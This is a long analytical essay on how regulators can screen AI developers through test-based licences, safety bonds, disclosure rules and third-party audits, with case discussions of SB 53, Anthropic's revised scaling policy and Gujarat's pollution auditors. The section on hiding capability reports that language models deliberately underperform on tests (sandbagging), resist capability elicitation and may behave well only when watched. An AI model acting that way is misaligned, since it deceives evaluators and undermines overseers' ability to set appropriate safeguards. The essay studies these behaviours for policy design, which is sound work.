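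Singh and colleagues proved that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of forbidden patterns of test results is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit counts as breaking the rule. If the set is convex, any random mixture of forbidden patterns is also forbidden.

Suppose a rule requires more than 75% accuracy for each of two groups of people. One model is right 100% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, and another model does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each question complies, because it is right 80% of the time for both groups. If a licence pays according to the result of one test question, this mixture earns the average of what the two models would earn, so it can't recover the licence fee if neither model can. Then an honest provider whose single model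 is right 80% of the time for both groups can't recover the fee either, because its test results look the same as the mixture's.

Regulators often require companies to pass every item on a checklist, but the theorem implies that such rules usually can't be enforced perfectly in this way. Singh and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The regulator can forbid the mixtures as well, though this will drive out some providers that obey the original rule. Or it can replace the checklist with a limit on an average, such as accuracy weighted across groups, because a limit of this kind always meets the condition.

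The problem may be smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. A regulator could base a licence on hundreds of test results together and grant it only if the measured accuracy was high for both groups. This rule would exclude both lopsided models and admit the mixture, and it would misjudge mainly the providers close to the limit. Whether the regulator should admit the mixture depends on the rule's purpose. The mixture achieves equal accuracy, but a provider could also use mixtures to hide a behaviour that the regulator wants to eliminate.

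Singh and colleagues demonstrated such hiding in a simulation. The regulator prohibited three patterns of results, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. When the regulator compared the results with each prohibited pattern separately, it granted a profitable licence because the mixture did not resemble any of them closely enough. Entry became unprofitable when the regulator also prohibited every mixture of the patterns.

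Singh and colleagues also tested licences on models that classify pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often learned to rely on the background. They counted this model as non-compliant, and a model they had trained to do well on the unusual pictures as compliant. The fee was 15 and the most a licence could pay was 250. After the first 300 test pictures, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum, while the ordinary model's licence never earned back the fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases such as waterbirds on land.

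In another simulation, the rule limited the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. Providers entered only if their difference was about 0.45 or less, because the regulator's measure tended to overstate the difference. The licence therefore kept out the providers that broke the rule, but also some that obeyed it.

These experiments show that the payments work as calculated, but they didn't involve real companies deciding whether to enter. The theory assumes that providers know how their models will perform and respond rationally to the fee. The method also needs test results that resemble the model's performance in use. It could work for a model's error rate or its resistance to attacks, but not for catastrophic risk, because a regulator can't collect a few hundred catastrophic outcomes to work out what a licence should pay.

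## When a commitment cannot be enforced

A bond can test a developer's safety claim without the hundreds of results that a licence based on test scores needs. But the regulator must be able to collect the money if the model fails, and developers must believe that the regulator will do so.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a lighter regulatory track is worth $50 million to a developer. In return, the developer agrees to pay a penalty F if its model causes a serious incident within a year. The chance of an incident is 1% for a safe developer and 10% for a risky one. Only the safe developer will take the lighter track if

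0.01F < $50 million < 0.10F,

so the penalty has to be between $500 million and $5 billion. Below that range both developers take the track, and above it neither does.

If half of all incidents stay hidden, the developers' chances of paying fall to 0.5% and 5%, and both bounds double, to $1 billion and $10 billion. The range between them disappears if the risky developer is much better at hiding incidents. If it hid 95% of them while the safe one hid half, each would have a 0.5% chance of paying, and no penalty could separate them. A larger penalty also gives both developers a stronger reason to hide incidents.

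The two sides may also disagree about what caused an incident. A developer can argue that a customer misused its model or that a rival's model did the damage. If it wins half of these disputes, the effect is the same as if half of its incidents stayed hidden. Blaming the wrong company does more harm, because it adds the same risk to safe and risky developers.

Demanding the money in advance would make it easier to collect, but tying up cash is expensive. If the developer could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a $500 million deposit would cost it $25 million a year even without an incident. Both developers would bear this cost equally, so it narrows the range.

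| Situation | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident comes to light | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Half of incidents stay hidden | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Half stay hidden, and each developer has a 1% chance of wrongful blame | $833 million | $3.3 billion |
| Every incident comes to light, but the deposit costs 5% a year | $333 million | $833 million |

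All these figures assume that the lighter track is worth the same to both developers. It may be worth more to the risky one, whose model could fail a full review. If it were worth $500 million to the risky developer and $50 million to the safe one, no penalty would work even if every incident were discovered.

### Limited assets and insurance

If a risky developer has only $300 million, even a $5 billion penalty costs it at most $30 million on average, so it will take the lighter track. Its shareholders have *limited liability*, so they can lose their investment but don't owe the rest. A serious incident may also lead to lawsuits that use up the company's money before the regulator can collect.

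Insurance would let a small developer take on a large penalty. If the penalty is $800 million, an insurer that can tell safe developers from risky ones will charge a safe one about $8 million and a risky one about $80 million, so only the safe one will want the track. But an insurer that can't tell them apart, and has as many safe customers as risky ones, will charge both $44 million. Both will then take the track, and the regulator will learn nothing. Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer is better than the regulator at judging risk, which it has a reason to try to be because its own money is at stake.

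### A regulator that uses honesty against the reporter

The regulator also has to keep its promises. By the *revelation principle*, which economists often rely on, a regulator that uses any menu or bond could get the same outcome by asking reporters directly for their private information and promising to treat each answer as the menu or bond would have. A reporter then has no reason to lie, because lying would get it only what it could have had by choosing another item from the menu. But this depends on the regulator keeping its promise once it has heard the answer.

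A receiver is often tempted to break a commitment that cannot be enforced, as Soviet planners did when they responded to honest targets by setting harder ones. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and reporters learn from it to hide what they know.

The same could happen with the bond. A developer that turns down the lighter track reveals that it is risky. Suppose the regulator responds with extra rules that cost the developer $30 million a year for five years. A risky developer would then gain $200 million by posing as safe, instead of $50 million, ignoring interest and the chance that an incident exposes it. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it.

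The regulator might also tighten the rules for developers that took the lighter track, because it now knows they can meet a higher standard. If that costs each of them $40 million, a safe developer gains only $10 million from the track and will decline it if the penalty is above $1 billion. A risky developer that poses as safe still gains $160 million, so only a penalty above $1.6 billion would deter it. No penalty can then deter risky developers and still be acceptable to safe ones.

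A regulator can't promise never to react, since it asks about danger in order to act on it. It could promise to respond to a newly reported danger by requiring the same safeguards from every developer, so that the one that reported it doesn't fall behind its rivals. It could also promise to keep some rules unchanged for a fixed period. Either promise would be more credible if it were written into law than if it were only a policy that the next government could drop.

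### Settling for less

Even a regulator that intends to collect a penalty may change its mind when payment is due. Suppose a developer owes $1 billion after an incident and says that paying would force it to close its safety team. The regulator might settle for $400 million. If developers expect this, a $1 billion penalty deters them only as much as a $400 million one, which is too little to keep the risky developer out. The regulator could set a higher penalty to compensate, but that would also make the developer's plea more convincing.

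Supply contracts have the same weakness. When demand collapses, a buyer and a supplier can both gain by cancelling an order for parts that the supplier hasn't made yet. If the buyer expects to settle cheaply, its firm order is weaker evidence that it believes its forecast.

An independent trustee could hold the bond and pay it out automatically when a specified event occurs. This would make the bond harder to renegotiate, but the contract would have to define the event precisely enough to leave little room for dispute.

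### Who stays away

A heavy penalty can deter safe developers without deterring risky ones that can't pay it in full. At a penalty of $6 billion, a safe developer with plenty of money expects to lose $60 million, so it turns down the $50 million track. A risky start-up with only $300 million can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose $30 million and accepts. A regulator could prevent this by admitting only developers that prove they can pay, but that would shut out small companies with safe models.

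### Promises that developers write for themselves

Leading AI developers have not posted bonds of this kind, but they publish safety policies that describe when they will test a model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. A company can usually rewrite such a policy whenever it likes. Like a supplier under voluntary compliance, it will keep its promise only while doing so is in its interest, though it may lose the trust of customers and staff if it breaks the promise.

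California's SB 53 has given some of these promises legal force since the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

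The allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May. In it, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the safety documents for OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that this policy doesn't cover loss of control.

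OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the published documents, but it is harder to know whether OpenAI assessed the risks without publishing the results, or whether a court would consider the omission a violation.

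The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, notes that this law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. This gives them a reason to promise less. An outsider can catch a company that promised four risk tiers and published none more easily than one that promised to "consider" the risks. The law is also far weaker than the bond in the example, since fines are at most $1 million per violation.

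### How Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its main safety policy and keeps a public record of the changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's 2023 commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards required for models that crossed them.

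By then Anthropic had already dropped some smaller promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company withdrew a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through tricks that bypass its safeguards than through theft. But it made this change in the same month it first put the standard into effect, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the company had learned something or wanted a standard that was easier to meet.

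The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that could cause a catastrophe | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Protecting models that greatly speed up AI research from theft by states | Required | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research |
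| Public account of the overall risk | Key materials from its evaluations | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which may be when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

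Outsiders also have difficulty telling when the promises apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to decide this and will have to use its judgment. A regulator would know even less about how close Anthropic's rivals were.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. The weakening therefore mainly affects what the company will do about future models.

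Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The same post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying to the post says that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as conditional on rivals, and calls the change "massive".

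A regulator should give little weight to a promise that a company can withdraw just before keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company commits to publishing a new version by the day it takes effect. The company could therefore announce a change and act on it the same day.

### Why a fixed promise can be a bad one

A developer that wrote detailed safety rules in 2023 had to guess what models would be able to do years later. In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were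 available by the time such studies finished.

Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

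Anthropic says that having to meet the standard in its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A promise can therefore be useful inside a company even if nobody outside can enforce it.

Nonbinding goals can work too. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October, almost three months early. This is one self-assessed success on a goal the company already thought it could probably reach, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic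 would keep to a goal that meant giving up a profitable release.

A promise can allow for new knowledge without leaving the developer free to excuse itself. For example, a developer could promise to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, or to weaken it only if an outside reviewer agreed that the evidence had changed. Either condition would let the developer correct a mistake in its policy but make it harder to drop the promise in the middle of a race.

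### Waiting for rivals

Anthropic defends conditional promises mainly by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful companies. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

This can be a good reason to make a promise conditional, but a developer needs to know what its rivals are doing. Suppose two developers would each gain $200 million if both paused, because an accident would become less likely. A developer that paused alone would lose $1 billion, and one that didn't pause would gain nothing. Each should pause only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will. If both are only 70% sure, neither pauses, though both would be better off if they did. Outside inspection could give them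 the confidence they need. But if a developer could gain more than $200 million by racing ahead while its rival paused, it would race even if it were certain the rival would pause, and only a penalty or a law could make it pause too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), now proposes such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and would limit the speed of development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

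### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a joint promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

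The one-page document asks each company for four kinds of control, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). An outside auditor should assess whether the company's controls work, and an independent committee of its board should receive the results. The company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works.

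The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". A developer with a dangerous model could sign it as easily as one with a safe model, so the signatures don't help a regulator tell them apart. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026) in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Refusing to sign doesn't reveal much either, since a company might refuse because it has something to hide or because it takes its promises seriously.

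The accord could still do some good if companies carry it out, because auditors would produce new evidence. But under its terms the auditors report to the company's own board, which may have the same reasons as its managers to keep bad news from the government. The accord's text is at least public. An earlier voluntary framework came out of a White House meeting with AI companies in August, and the government kept it private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, so outsiders can't hold companies to what they promised in it.

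In October the leaders of a new federal task force on AI warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting problems. One of the leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so developers have to decide how candid to be before they know how the government will use what they tell it.

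## Tests, disclosure and audits

A regulator that can't rely on a developer's promises can ask for verifiable evidence, such as test results and logs. A developer can withhold such evidence but not fake it, so the regulator can also learn from what the developer doesn't show.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose an outside laboratory tests every developer's safeguards, and scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Each developer can publish its true score or withhold it, and wants the regulator to think the score is high.

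If the regulator assumes that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, and once the regulator lowers its estimate to match, developers with scores between 25 and 50 do better by publishing too. The next estimate is 12.5, and this process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

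Unravelling doesn't require a disclosure law, and it works however large the developers' bias is. In Crawford and Sobel's model of unverifiable reports, a large bias prevented all communication. Here, the regulator learns the true scores even though every developer would like it to believe its score is 100.

But the argument depends on several conditions. One is that publishing does the developer little harm. If publishing hurts a developer as much as a 10-point drop in the regulator's estimate would, perhaps because the details help attackers, developers with scores below 20 will stay silent.

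The regulator must also know that the developer has a result to publish. Suppose only three quarters of developers have taken the test. The regulator then estimates a silent developer's score at 33, and every tested developer with a lower score can stay silent and pass as untested. If 96% have taken the test, those with scores below 17 can still do this. The regulator could prevent this by making the test compulsory, or by having the laboratory report which developers it has tested.

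A more basic difficulty for AI is that a test can prove an ability much more easily than the lack of one. A model that completes a task can clearly do it, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor instructions, or may have underperformed deliberately. Unravelling should therefore work fairly well for customers, who want capable models, because a company with a good model can show what it does. It works badly for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, because the developer of a dangerous model could test less thoroughly and produce the same evidence as the developer of a harmless one.

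### Receivers who aren't suspicious enough

People also infer less from silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld.

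The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. In the example with test scores, if a regulator always read silence as a score of 40, every developer that scored below 40 would stay silent. Their average score would be 20, so the regulator would overrate them by 20 points on average.

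Regulators are probably more suspicious than participants in a laboratory game. But they also need feedback to learn how suspicious to be, and they get hardly any about catastrophic risk.

Governments often deal with the problem by making disclosure compulsory. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, review evidence from other markets. When labelling is voluntary, food companies with healthy products label them, but those with unhealthy products often don't. Compulsory labels show buyers which products are unhealthy and change what people buy. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices.

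Erlei and colleagues then tested how people use such information about AI. Participants made a series of predictions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of which were bad. One group saw nothing about the systems' quality, and another saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its training data. Seeing accuracy alone improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it helped less when most of the pool was bad.

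Another group saw both measures. They avoided the bad systems but were too cautious about the good ones, handing over only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had handed over everything. The researchers decided what to display, so the experiment is evidence about how people read disclosures, not about what companies would choose to hide.

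### The best of 27 scores

A company can mislead with genuine test results by choosing which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena, a website that became the best-known ranking of AI models, asks visitors to vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million of these comparisons, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before the release of its Llama 4 models.

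If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, it would be about 8 points too high. A reader who knew about the 27 attempts could subtract 20 points, but the site had not disclosed the practice. In reality the versions probably differed in quality, so part of a high score would reflect a better model. But the site also did not guarantee that the high-scoring version was the one the company offered to the public.

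Some companies also received far more data from the site than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that has seen similar questions in advance can therefore make its model look more capable than it would be on unfamiliar tasks. This weakens the assumption that nobody can fake a high score, so a regulator should keep its test questions secret.

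The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. Their main proposal is that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

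The same rule would be useful for safety tests, though this is an inference. Suppose a model has a real danger, and each of five outside teams independently has a 50% chance of finding it. A developer that hires all five in private has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it can publish while withholding the rest. If each team had to register its test with the regulator before starting, the regulator would know how many results to ask for.

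### When a capable model can pose as a weaker one

Choosing the best score makes a model look more capable than it is. When a high score brings restrictions, the incentive is to make the model look less capable, which is harder to rule out. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on the fact that an AI can deliberately fail tests it could pass but cannot pass tests beyond its ability. Its test results therefore set a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit.

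Whether a capable AI hides its ability depends on what a higher score brings. The same reasoning applies to a developer that decides how thoroughly to test its model. Suppose a regulator grants more access to the market at each of three capability levels but also demands more safeguards. These invented figures are in millions of dollars:

| Level the developer shows | Value of access | Cost of safeguards | Net gain | Net gain if level three costs 58 |
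|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2 |

A developer with a level-three model can show any of the three levels, and when safeguards cost 30 it does best by showing level three. A developer with a level-two model would like the gain of 30 from showing level three but can't demonstrate that ability, so it shows level two. The regulator learns every model's true level without having to punish anyone.

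If the cost of safeguards at level three rises to 58, the top developer gains only 2 by showing its model's full ability and 10 by showing level two. It will therefore show level two, and the most capable model will have weaker safeguards than it had when the regulator asked for less. The regulator can require level-three safeguards that cost up to 50 without giving the developer a reason to hide its model's full ability.

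A regulator that needs safeguards costing 58 has to make hiding capability less attractive. It could raise the cost at level two to 18 and at level one to 3, so that every level brings a net gain of 2, but this would burden developers of weaker models for no safety reason. It could make access at level three more valuable, for example with government contracts. Or it could test models itself, with enough access and skill to make poor performance hard to fake.

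### Does bias rise or fall with capability?

Bergemann and colleagues also model an AI whose aims differ from those of the people it works for. The AI learns what the right action is and then acts, but it may be biased toward going further than it should. The designer can't check what the right action is and can only set a limit in advance, based on the ability the AI has demonstrated.

For example, suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the company's loss grows with the square of the error. An agent with a bias of $10 always wants to spend $10 too much. The best spending limit for it is $90, because the limit then matters only when the right amount is above $80, and in those cases the right amount averages $90. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bias of $30 should have a limit of $70.

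Suppose a weak kind of agent can handle purchases of up to $80 and has a bias of $30, while a strong kind can handle any purchase and has a bias of $10. The company would like to give the weak agent a limit of $70 and the strong one a limit of $90. It can do so by testing them, and it then does as well as if it had known from the start which kind each agent was. The test works because the strong agent gains by showing what it can do, and the weak agent can't complete the larger purchases needed to qualify for the higher limit.

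If the biases are reversed, the company wants to let the weak agent spend the full $80 it can handle but limit the strong one to $70. The strong agent would then fail the larger purchases on purpose to get the higher limit. The test becomes useless, and the company's best option is to set one limit for both, which is about $78 if the two kinds are equally common. The damage is small in this example, since the average squared error is only about 4% higher than with full knowledge.

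Bergemann and colleagues proved both results for rules that set an upper limit of this kind. If bias never rises with capability, the designer does as well with testing as with full knowledge. If it never falls, the designer gains nothing by asking for reports instead of setting a single well-chosen limit. In mixed cases, such as when only models of middling ability are badly biased, the designer should treat some neighbouring capability levels alike and give the most capable models more freedom.

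It is hard to know which case applies to real AI systems. More capable systems might come to share human values more closely, or they might pursue their own aims more effectively. The theory also assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with capability and avoids the ratchet effect by keeping its promise about what each test result will lead to.

There is good evidence that language models can sandbag. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately scored lower after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability. They also cite work by van der Weij and colleagues in which models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities but kept their scores on general ones. During training meant to bring out an ability, some models have resisted by not trying the actions that would have revealed it. Researchers have tried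 to uncover hidden abilities by adding a little random noise to a model, but Bergemann and colleagues say concealment tends to persist despite countermeasures.

A model may end up sandbagging without understanding the rules. If a company retrains every model it catches misbehaving and keeps the others, it may select for models that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

The published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fit the theory well, since all three tie stricter safeguards to higher measured capability. A more capable model is also worth more to release, so these policies encourage sandbagging only when the extra safeguards cost more than the extra access is worth, as at level three in the example.

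### What makes an audit a deterrent

If tests can miss a hidden ability and companies can choose which results to publish, a regulator may want somebody to check the reports. An audit deters a false report if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a bad test result. If auditors examine one report in five and find 80% of the problems in those, the chance of detection is 16%, so the penalty has to exceed about $312 million to deter the developer. Examining every report would lower this to $62.5 million. Under California's SB 53, where fines are at most $1 million per violation, even an audit that never missed anything would deter only false reports that gained the developer less than that, unless the developer also feared for its reputation.

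In the formula, the auditor finds a fixed share of problems, but real auditors have their own reasons to find or overlook them. A field experiment in India measured how much those reasons matter.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. To keep auditors honest, the rules barred them from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of any auditor who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. Doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors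 were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor by lottery and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning the factories. In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

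The researchers also ran backchecks in the old system for comparison, without telling the auditors that this might happen. These auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

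Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the authorities had punished about a tenth of the factories by cutting off their water or electricity.

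Some reports were still false under the new system. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, against 14% in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee and the backchecks as one package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts support one another. A higher fee without backchecks would not stop a factory from bribing the auditor, and backchecks would do little if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Comparisons between the two years suggest that the accuracy bonus also helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

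### Should AI developers hire their own verifiers?

Several American laws and bills now rely on private auditors for AI, and most let the developer choose its auditor. Typically, the state would license *independent verification organisations*, which compete to certify that developers meet its safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such organisations and have them report to federal overseers. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five of them, and a developer they certify will find it easier to defend itself in court.

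Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster. But AI Frontiers' 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a financial reason to be lenient. Audits in Gujarat failed under the same arrangement.

California is also building a market for AI audits. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked experts to recommend whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. That month more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards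 for independent evaluators. Standards and registries can keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors also had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years.

Advocates often compare AI auditors to accounting firms, as in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Companies pay their accountants too, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the US financial regulator (SEC) supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law did not include this requirement. They also cite a study of a credit rating agency in which an internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business.

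The threat of losing a licence may be especially weak for AI verifiers because there are so few large developers. Suppose a verifier has several equally valuable clients, and any client that fails an audit leaves. If the verifier passes a client that should fail, it keeps that client but risks losing its licence, and with it all its clients. With ten clients, the verifier does better by failing the client if the chance of exposure is above 10%. With two, the chance has to be above 50%, because each client provides half of the verifier's income.

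AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the organisation judging the risk loses its own money if it judges badly. An insurer has reason to be accurate about losses it expects to pay. But it may collect premiums for decades before a catastrophe occurs, and like a developer, it can't lose more than it owns.

Gujarat's system would be simpler to copy. Developers could pay a fee into a central fund, and the regulator could assign verifiers at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests. This should work for any test that a second team can run on the same model, such as an attempt to break its safeguards. Repeating tests would cost little compared with training a model. A verifier's opinion that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable would be harder to check, because a second team could only offer another opinion. And with few developers and few qualified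 verifiers, the same pairs would soon recur, which would give verifiers some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Employees as a second source

Employees may know what a company has withheld from its auditor. Even if each employee is unlikely to speak up, the chance that at least one will can be substantial. If 20 people know about a hidden test result and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. A penalty of about $110 million would then be enough to deter a false report worth $50 million to the company. If only four people knew, or only four felt safe enough to report, the chance would fall to 11% and the penalty would have to be about $436 million.

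Legal protection therefore matters most when it covers many people. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees the buried result may have no protection under this law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's expert group had earlier stressed the importance of whistleblowers, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* found that the group's advice fell short of the best international practice.

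The calculation probably overstates the risk to the company, because colleagues don't decide independently. They may all feel loyal to the company or own stock in it, and each may wait for someone else to act. A company can also respond by telling fewer people about bad results, which would make its safety work worse.

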